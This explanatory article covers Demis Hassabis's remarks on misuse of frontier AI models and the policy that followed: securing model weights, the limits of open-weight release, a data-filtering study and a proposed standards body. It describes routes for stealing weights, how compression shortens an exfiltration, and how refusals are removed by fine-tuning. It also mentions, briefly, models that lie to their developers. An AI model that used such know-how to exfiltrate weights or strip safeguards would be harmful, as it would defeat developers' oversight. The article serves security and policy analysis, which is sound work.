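# Demis Hassabis on rogue states, open weights and the misuse of frontier AI models (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2024)

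## What Hassabis said in the interview

In a February 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis asked advocates of freely downloadable AI models "how does one stop bad actors, individuals or up to rogue states" from using such powerful, general-purpose systems for harm. He said that he did not know the answer, and that he had not heard a "compelling, clear answer" from those who favour "just open sourcing everything".

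The Dwarkesh Podcast (2024) released the hour-long episode on 28 February. Most of it is about how to make models more capable. Misuse comes up for about six minutes from the fortieth minute, and for about another minute just before the end. By October 2026, Hassabis had changed jobs to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the move that August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

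### Weights, and who holds them

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds in examples, checks the model's output and adjusts the weights to improve it. The finished model's abilities, such as translating a letter or writing code, depend on these weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the weights can be copied cheaply because they are stored as files. Anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer may never find out.

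Most of the strongest models (the "frontier" models) are closed. The developer keeps the weights on its own machines, and users send requests to them through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Some arrangements fall between these two. OpenAI, for instance, has let customers adapt GPT-5 to their own needs without handing over the weights.

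Hassabis, like many people in the field, says "open source" where "open weights" would be more exact. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach licences that restrict use. The weights matter most to the question of misuse.

The other term that Patel and Hassabis assume listeners know is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, or a hospital to take medical notes. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a weapon. But the refusals are stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with more training. The weight files also don't include the developer's monitoring or account bans.

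Someone who steals a closed model and someone who downloads an open one therefore both end up with a copy that its developer can't monitor or switch off. But Bengio and colleagues point out that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, so the thief may well get the better model.

### Security against theft

Before theft came up, Patel asked Hassabis what he would have to see to halt the training of Gemini 2, the next version of Google's main model. Hassabis described a system that did something its developers had explicitly told it not to do and then lied about it. Ideally, he said, they would then pause and find out why. He said of the models of early 2024, "The systems that are around today are not dangerous, in my opinion", but thought that systems might be dangerous in a few years. He was talking about models that misbehave on their own rather than people who misuse them,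 but his answer gives a sense of how urgent he thought both problems were.

By October 2026, Hassabis's public judgement had changed less than one might expect given how much stronger models had become. At a conference in Dublin, he called that year's AI hacking incidents "early warning shots" and said that present systems were still not powerful enough to cause major damage, as The News International reported in *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). But his timeline had shortened, and he warned that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security did not catch up.

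Google DeepMind's two main rivals had each published a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous capabilities and commits the company to halt development, or withhold the product, unless it has matching safeguards. Patel asked whether Google DeepMind would do the same, and Hassabis said yes. He said the company already had such rules "implicitly", in internal safety councils chaired by colleagues such as his co-founder Shane Legg, and would talk about them more publicly that year. It did so on 17 May 2024, when *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the first version. The company has since revised the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), with version 3.1 following in April 2026.

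Patel then asked how Hassabis thought about securing model weights, which rogue actors or foreign agents might steal and fine-tune "to do crazy things". Hassabis split his answer into two parts, security and open source. On security, he said that Google DeepMind had Google's firewall and cloud protection, which he thought "best in class in the world corporately", as well as its own protections around its code. He felt "pretty good" about this double layer, but added that one could never be complacent and that the defences had to keep improving.

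Hassabis described several ways to protect model weights. One was the hardened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for experiments, which he had said earlier was meant "both to keep the AI in and to keep hackers out". Google DeepMind was also considering specially secured data centres and protections built into hardware. "Maybe in the next three, four, five years" (between early 2027 and early 2029), it would also want air gaps, which would disconnect the computers holding the weights from outside networks. He thought every frontier laboratory should be taking such measures, because "rogue nation-states and other dangerous actors" would have a strong incentive to steal the weights.

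Hassabis named no state, and he described Google's cyber defences as already the best in the world. Patel first published the episode with a title ending in "Rogue Nations Threat", and later replaced those words with "AlphaFold". Someone who knew only the original title could easily and wrongly assume that Hassabis had accused a particular government or warned about his own company's security.

Hassabis was judging his own company's defences as its chief executive, and he offered no test results or outside audit to support his estimate. The word "corporately" limited his comparison to other companies. He did not claim that the defences could withstand the intelligence service of a determined state, which is much harder. He expected to want air gaps within a few years, which suggests that he did not think the existing arrangement would be enough for future models.

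Patel also pressed him about employees who already have permission to open the files, against whom a firewall does little. Patel guessed that dozens to hundreds of researchers had such access, and asked for a plan that would make reaching the weights an "extremely strenuous process" and prevent any individual from carrying them out. Hassabis neither confirmed nor disputed the number. He said one had to balance security against collaboration and the speed of progress. He also wanted outsiders, such as academics and the British and American AI safety institutes, to be able to attack the systems in search of flaws (red teaming), though they would not necessarily need the weights. Inside the company, he said, processes made sure that only people who needed access had it, and as systems became more capable, "one has to look at the access question". This is the vaguest part of what he said about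 security, because he gave neither the plan Patel had asked for nor a level of capability at which the rules would tighten.

### The question about open source

Hassabis brought up open release without Patel asking about it. The subject is relevant because guarding one model's weights achieves little if a model of similar ability is free to download.

He began by defending openness. "We're huge proponents of open source and open science", he told Patel, and he listed what the company had given away: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; and GraphCast, then the most recent, which forecasts the weather. He also listed the transformer, a design invented by colleagues at Google and now used in most general-purpose models. Publishing that design differs from releasing weights, because it still costs a fortune to turn the design into a frontier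 model, whereas anyone who downloads the weights has the finished product.

Hassabis's worry began only with what he called "general-purpose foundational technology". He did not explain why AlphaFold and GraphCast fell outside that category. Presumably it was because they are narrow. GraphCast can only forecast the weather, whoever uses it, while a system that can write software and discuss chemistry can serve many purposes, including ones its makers never considered.

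Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), a blogger who follows AI closely, posted *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* on the forum LessWrong on 2 March, three days after the episode came out. He took Hassabis to favour openness for systems like AlphaFold and AlphaGo "that can't be misused". That claim is stronger than anything Hassabis said. Hassabis distinguished specialised systems from general ones, which is easier to defend than claiming that nobody could ever misuse a specialised one.

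He was challenging a fairly small group, those who would open-source everything. He told Patel that there had to be "some balance" and that where to strike it was a complex question. He did not call for a ban on open weights, which would have been odd given that Google publishes its own open-weight models, the Gemma family. People had downloaded Gemma models more than 900 million times by August 2026, according to Pichai and Hassabis. His wording does place the burden of proof on those who want to release a model, which is one of the points that advocates of open weights dispute.

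### A model that could help build a pandemic weapon

Near the end of the hour, Patel asked Hassabis to suppose that tests showed the next model could help a layperson build a biological weapon capable of causing a pandemic. He asked how Hassabis would keep the weights from getting out, and what would have to be true before Hassabis was comfortable releasing the model.

On the weights, Hassabis referred to his earlier comments on cybersecurity and added that one would have to monitor everything. On release, he said that if red teaming or outside testing uncovered such a capability, "we would have to fix that loophole". Depending on the problem, he said, the company might give the model a different constitution (a written set of principles that developers train a model to follow) or different guardrails, do more reinforcement learning from human feedback (training guided by people's ratings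 of the model's answers), or remove some of the training data. It would need the right tests to detect the capability, and would then have to fix it before the model was "deployed generally, for sure".

He listed these remedies side by side, but they are not equally effective against someone who holds the weights. A constitution or more human feedback changes what the model produces but leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, and fine-tuning can bring it out again. Removing the dangerous material from the training data keeps the model from learning it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

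Hassabis's answer also doesn't address the period before the model is repaired. Testers can only discover the capability once the model has it, so the company's servers hold a dangerous set of weights until the repair is finished. During that period, safety depends entirely on the security he had described fifteen minutes earlier. His condition covered only general deployment, and he did not say whether the company could keep using the unrepaired model internally or offer it to a few selected customers.

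Mowshowitz disliked the word "loophole" because he thought it reflected a habit of patching the specific failures one foresees instead of thinking about failure in general. He has a point, since testers mainly find what they think to look for. But Hassabis had himself put detection first, and his list of possible testers included government institutes and academics. Mowshowitz's view of the whole interview was also mixed. Nothing he heard about Google DeepMind surprised him. He thought its leaders understood the problems and wanted to solve them, but they had no detailed plans that seemed hopeful to him. He thought the best concrete news was the promise to publish a safety framework.

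Patel's hypothetical case soon became real. Bengio and colleagues write that in the year after January 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, but released them anyway with additional safeguards. Hassabis had talked about a capability that testers find and engineers then fix, whereas these developers were unsure whether their models had the capability. The safeguards they added also protect a closed model only as long as its weights stay with the developer.

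## How frontier model weights could be stolen and how they are protected

Stealing a frontier model would be far cheaper for a state than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about 750 words. A thief would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model, although serving many users would still take a lot of AI chips.

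A stolen copy would also free the state from the refusals, monitoring and account bans it would face as an ordinary customer. The state might want to catch up with a rival, too. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a theft could erase years of a country's technological lead. The lead might open up again, though, because a copied model goes out of date and the thief doesn't get the people and methods that produce the next one.

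### Routes to the weights, and defences

RAND counted 38 ways to steal model weights, and attackers had already used the vast majority of them on real targets. Hackers can break in over the network through flawed software or stolen passwords. An employee can copy the files for money, under threat, or for a foreign intelligence service that planted them in the company. A supplier can pass on compromised software or equipment, perhaps unknowingly. Some attackers can enter the building. A developer has to guard against all of these, since excellent network security achieves little if a backup of the weights is poorly protected on another server.

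Developers can therefore reduce the risk by keeping few copies, on dedicated machines, and logging every use. They also have to decide who can open the files. Patel had guessed that dozens to hundreds of researchers could. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted companies to cut that number to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thought better tools could ease much of this conflict. Most researchers need to run or train the model, which they can do through software that runs the experiment and returns the result without letting them copy the weights. Companies can also vet their staff and require a second person to approve sensitive actions, so that bribing one employee isn't enough to steal the weights.

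These measures depend on software, and a state may know of flaws in it years before anyone else. RAND wanted the most important protections against states to be built into hardware. Its experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted in the machine's memory and only a sealed-off part of the chip can read them. The technique was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* still described dedicated hardware for guarding weights as a future possibility.

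Frontier models are also very large, which helps the defender because they take longer to copy. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy all of it overnight, in about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days. In that time, someone might well notice the theft, and the developer might replace the model.

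*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for building such a cap into the hardware, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the software and nobody has detected the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) ranks upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences, but a thief might compress the files first. Compressing them to a quarter of their size would cut a 185-day upload to 46 days, so the cap needs a generous margin.

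Limiting output is difficult because a popular model legitimately sends out a lot of data. If a service produces a million tokens per second across all its users, at roughly four bytes each, it sends out 4 megabytes per second. At that rate, weights disguised as answers could leave in under six days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

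Later work tries to get around the problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests sending out less data, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the outgoing text is what the model would have produced, which makes smuggled data easier to spot. The aim is to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

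An air gap disconnects a system from outside networks altogether. A developer that accepts the inconvenience can isolate stored weights and some research this way. It can't fully isolate a model that serves the public, because users' requests must reach the machines holding the weights and answers must return within seconds. RAND therefore exempted production use from complete isolation even at its highest security level. Air gaps can also fail. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme around 2010 even though their control systems were not connected to the internet.

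### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. It listed an attack method if it found evidence that the method had worked in practice, if several experts vouched for unpublished cases, or if most of those who commented thought it likely to emerge. The experts then helped to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. For each class, RAND compiled the measures a defender would need. Each level in the table includes the measures of the levels above it.

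| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software for using the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
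| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on how to stop states ranged from thinking SL3 would be enough to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the missing pieces could take years to develop, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Companies would also have to give up a good deal of convenience. At SL5, for example, a company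 would refuse to connect outside equipment to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault.

Two outside estimates since then, neither of them an audit, put the leading laboratories around the middle of the scale. Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI security, guessed in an undated talk, *Security*, that most were finishing SL2 and getting to SL3, and that a few might be doing some of SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3, which is not designed to stop a state. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public promises.

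The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but some weights had leaked. RAND counted at least one leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023 after the company shared it with approved researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024. The absence of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

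### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind now uses RAND's scale in its own Frontier Safety Framework. The first version, in May 2024, set "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), that version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It described tiers of security but did not recommend one for each threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) added a recommended tier for each threshold in version 2.0 that February, and sharpened the threshold definitions in version 3.0 in September.

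The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that give substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks or with large-scale manipulation. This level is RAND's SL2 with additional measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The framework recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

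The strongest protection therefore goes to models that could speed up AI research, rather than to those that could help someone build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from such help have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. But a more capable thief could steal them and pass them on or publish them. The company accepts that well-resourced states might want a model for cyberattacks, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and judges that stronger security would slow innovation too much.

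These minimums look low next to Hassabis's own worry about "rogue nation-states". Only SL4 is meant to stop states, and only in their standard operations. The company says its actual security may often exceed its recommendations, and that these will only be effective if the whole field follows them. But it can also accept weaker security if this matches what others apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the new SL2+ standard but criticised the reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

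Hassabis had expected to want air gaps between early 2027 and early 2029. Version 3.1 gives no date for them. It first mentions isolating the weights at SL4, so the company has tied that step to a model's ability to automate AI research. Engineers elsewhere have worked out more details. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes "Weight Enclaves", closed-off areas that cap the flow of data out. In one of its examples, a powerful model inside the enclave sends out a high-level plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside carry it out. Neither document shows that a laboratory has built such a system.

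### The Linwei Ding case

On 6 March 2024, seven days after the podcast came out, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, The Wire China reported. The events described in the trial evidence had ended before Hassabis told Patel he felt "pretty good" about Google's protection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. During that time, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was setting up another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning from Google, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

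The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department did not mention model weights in its description of the stolen secrets. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. That August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison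 for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is also appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The Ding case counts against Hassabis's confidence. The firewall he praised is meant to keep outsiders out, but Ding was an insider who took files for most of a year and still worked at Google eight months later. Outside hackers have also used targeted phishing (deceptive messages) to get at trade secrets of Google and other American companies, in Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in 2010. But Google has had many years to improve its defences since then.

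But that doesn't mean Ding could have taken Gemini's weights. Even at a generous megabyte per page, two thousand pages take up 2 gigabytes, a thousandth the size of the trillion-parameter model above, so a limit that would stop the model might still let the documents through. Many engineers also need to read technical documents for their work, but few need to copy the weights.

### Distillation

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The result is not an exact copy, and the developer still needs a decent model to start from and the computing power to train it. Air gaps and locked-down files don't prevent this, because the rival uses the same interface as ordinary customers and the answers are what the company sells. The company can limit how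 much each account may ask, look for suspicious patterns and ban offenders, although a determined rival can spread its questions over many accounts.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers use it widely, and it is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. The Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik, in *USA* (2026), describes its legal status as less clear than that of ordinary trade-secret theft.

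People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In the same Reuters report, an unnamed American official said the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all publish the weights of many of their models, so if the accusation is right, anyone may already be able to download models with some abilities copied from closed American ones.

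## Why open release is hard to control, and the limits Hassabis proposed

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so defences against theft don't prevent its misuse. The developer has to limit misuse through decisions made before release, because very little can be done afterwards.

### What a developer can do about misuse

Suppose someone uses a closed model to write software for extorting hospitals. Every request passes through the developer's servers, where an automated filter may flag it. Staff can then read the exchange, close the account and perhaps tell the police. They can also find out how the person got past the model's refusals, and retrain the model or tighten the filter. Because the developer runs the only copy, all customers get the repaired version. Any of these steps can fail, for example if the filter misses the request or a banned customer returns under another name, but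 the developer gets several chances to stop the misuse.

Suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine. As *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, the developer can no longer monitor requests, screen the answers or revoke access. The developer can publish a repaired version, but the person has no reason to install it. Taking the original off the website doesn't affect copies people already made and passed on. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can watch for misuse and ban customers, but a criminal can avoid those companies.

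*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites findings by the UK AI Security Institute that training away an open model's refusals takes only minutes. The paper argues that restricting open models may make AI less safe, and points out that some closed models have a similar weakness. Researchers weakened the refusals of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. This is a fair objection to treating closed models as safe, but OpenAI could restrict or withdraw that service, while nobody can withdraw weights that other people have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also study an open model, unobserved, to find flaws that similar closed models share.

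Hassabis talked to Patel about fixing a "loophole" that testers find. Developers can do this at any time with a closed model, but only before release with an open one.

### Tests of a deliberately altered model

Before an open release, a developer needs to know what the model could do after someone alters it. OpenAI studied this before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, acted as a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

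The altered model scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model released about four months earlier, on three of four biology tests and one point higher on the fourth. In separate tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than an open-weight model from DeepSeek. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and worse than o3 at hacking.

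OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It had judged o3 to be below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the altered gpt-oss was also below it, and the company published the gpt-oss weights.

OpenAI was evaluating its own model, although it brought in SecureBio. The researchers also didn't alter the rival open models in the same way, so those models may be more dangerous than their scores suggest. If so, gpt-oss added even less danger than the comparison implies.

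The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. OpenAI argued for release partly on the grounds that gpt-oss had little marginal risk, meaning that it added little to what people could already do with other open models. But each release raises the baseline for the next one. A series of developers could each add a small, defensible amount of risk and together make a very dangerous model available. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, so the open model was not very far behind.

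### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data used to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues saw no substantial effect when they compared it with a similar model trained on the full amount.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered far more strictly. They trained several small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents that might relate to biological threats. The strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a second program to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

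The filtered models did much worse on questions about topics related to biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But that is about 1/1,800 of the text they were originally trained on, and a state or a well-funded group could afford to train them on much more.

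The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example in a scientific paper. This matters more as models learn to search the web for themselves. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), researchers have yet to develop a defence against this that withstands tampering.

Researchers now also dispute how much filtering makes a model resist further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. The same model can be written as different sets of numbers, which produce identical answers but respond differently to further training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that rewriting an unfiltered model in this way can, with little effort, make it look as resistant as a filtered one, even though it has lost none of its knowledge. The paper concludes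 that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for this effect. A filtered model still starts out with less knowledge.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge while training a model with one billion parameters. To catch up with an unfiltered model, it then needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model that had only been filtered. The effect is large, but the experiment used a very small model and ordinary medical text. The objection about rewriting may apply here too, since Glarou and Jaggi also measured resistance by the amount of retraining needed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still ranks strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but calls the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

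### Keeping open models a year behind

In August 2024, six months after telling Patel that he had no answer, Hassabis offered a partial one on Google DeepMind's podcast. He called open release a "one-way door". He thought openness was fine for the models of the time, but expected it to become dangerous in two to four years, or once models could act more independently. He therefore suggested that developers might publish only models about a year behind the frontier, and thought Google DeepMind would probably do so.

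Google's open-weight Gemma models roughly fit this idea. The company released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and reported that the largest version was comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a closed model it had announced 13 months earlier. But Google had improved Gemini 1.5 Pro since then, so the true lag was probably shorter. Google also makes Gemma models small enough to run on modest hardware, so they would be weaker than its best closed models even without a deliberate delay.

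At the current pace, AI models improve a lot in a year. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. That rate gives about 3.3 doublings a year, a roughly tenfold increase, so a model one year behind could handle tasks about a tenth as long.

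| Lag behind the frontier | Doublings | Length of task, relative to the frontier | If the frontier is at 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 | about 1/10 | 2.7 hours |
| 6 months | 1.7 | about 1/3 | 8.5 hours |
| 3 months | 0.8 | a little over 1/2 | 15 hours |

These figures assume a steady trend, and software tasks are only a rough guide to other abilities, such as help with biology.

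But open models keep improving too. Suppose that models become dangerous once they can handle 100-hour tasks. At METR's rate, frontier models would go from 27 hours to 100 in about seven months, and open models would get there a year later. The relative gap would be the same, but anyone could download the dangerous ability. The delay gives people a year to fix vulnerable software, prepare medical defences and learn from attempts to misuse the closed model, but it doesn't limit how capable open models eventually become.

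It also works only if other developers wait. O'Brien and colleagues put the usual lag at six to twelve months, using research from 2024. More recent sources suggest a shorter gap, but they measure it less carefully. The 2026 paper on protein models puts it at "a few months", and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says the gap in capability has narrowed considerably. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). Many observers suspected that Moonshot had used distillation, which could help developers catch up faster. Google could hold Gemma back for a year, but that would help little if people could download a stronger model elsewhere.

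### A standards body for frontier models

Hassabis's next proposal was meant to cover the whole industry. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), he called on the United States to set up a body to test the most capable models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of the open-source community.

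Developers would at first submit their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, but models below the frontier would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

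President Trump had already created a voluntary 30-day review by executive order that June, without giving the government power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Hassabis's proposal also had a voluntary part, but its main addition was the plan to make passing compulsory.

In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said the matter was urgent because within 18 months, or by about January 2028, open models beyond any government's control could have the hacking abilities of current models and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. He stressed that the leading companies' more powerful closed models would bring risks too. His proposed rules would also bind his own company.

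A review before release suits open models well, because that is the last point when developers can fix every copy. But the review would have to cover what the model could do after people modified it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, and Hassabis's essay doesn't mention testing modified versions. He also wanted developers to work with the body on serious flaws found after release, though developers of an open model could do little about the copies already in circulation.

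The exemption could create another gap. Hassabis wanted the body to define "frontier" by scores on a set of benchmarks, updated regularly as AI improved. If the required scores rise with the best models, an open model a year behind could be exempt even though it has the capabilities that made last year's frontier models worrying. A fixed danger threshold would avoid this but would bring more developers under the rules over time.

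The plan is weakest against weights published abroad. A foreign company would have to pass the tests only if it wanted American customers. Otherwise it could put its weights on a foreign website, where anyone could download them, including people in the United States. The government could forbid American businesses to host or sell the model, which would reduce its legitimate use but hardly deter someone planning an attack. Kahn adds that a country could still build a dangerous model outside the system for its own military or government. The plan would therefore need other countries' cooperation, and Hassabis hoped it would lead to shared international standards. China, where Moonshot and DeepSeek are based, may be hard to persuade. That same month, President Xi Jinping presented the country as a champion of open-source AI.

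### Reactions, and what became of the plan

Kahn reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation.

Critics doubted that a body funded by AI companies would be strict with them. FINRA has faced the same complaint for years. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, although the consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical reasons for a voluntary start, but wanted independent audits of companies' compliance and a precise plan for making the system mandatory. The Council on Foreign Relations'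 *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that such a body's success would depend on design choices then being made.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from his proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order won too little support inside the Trump administration, Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 attributed the failure to public opposition from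 the heads of Meta and Nvidia in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting.

The planned body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. According to the Chinese account, its founders did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, but might add them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared the body would make it harder for open-model developers to compete or to help write the standards.

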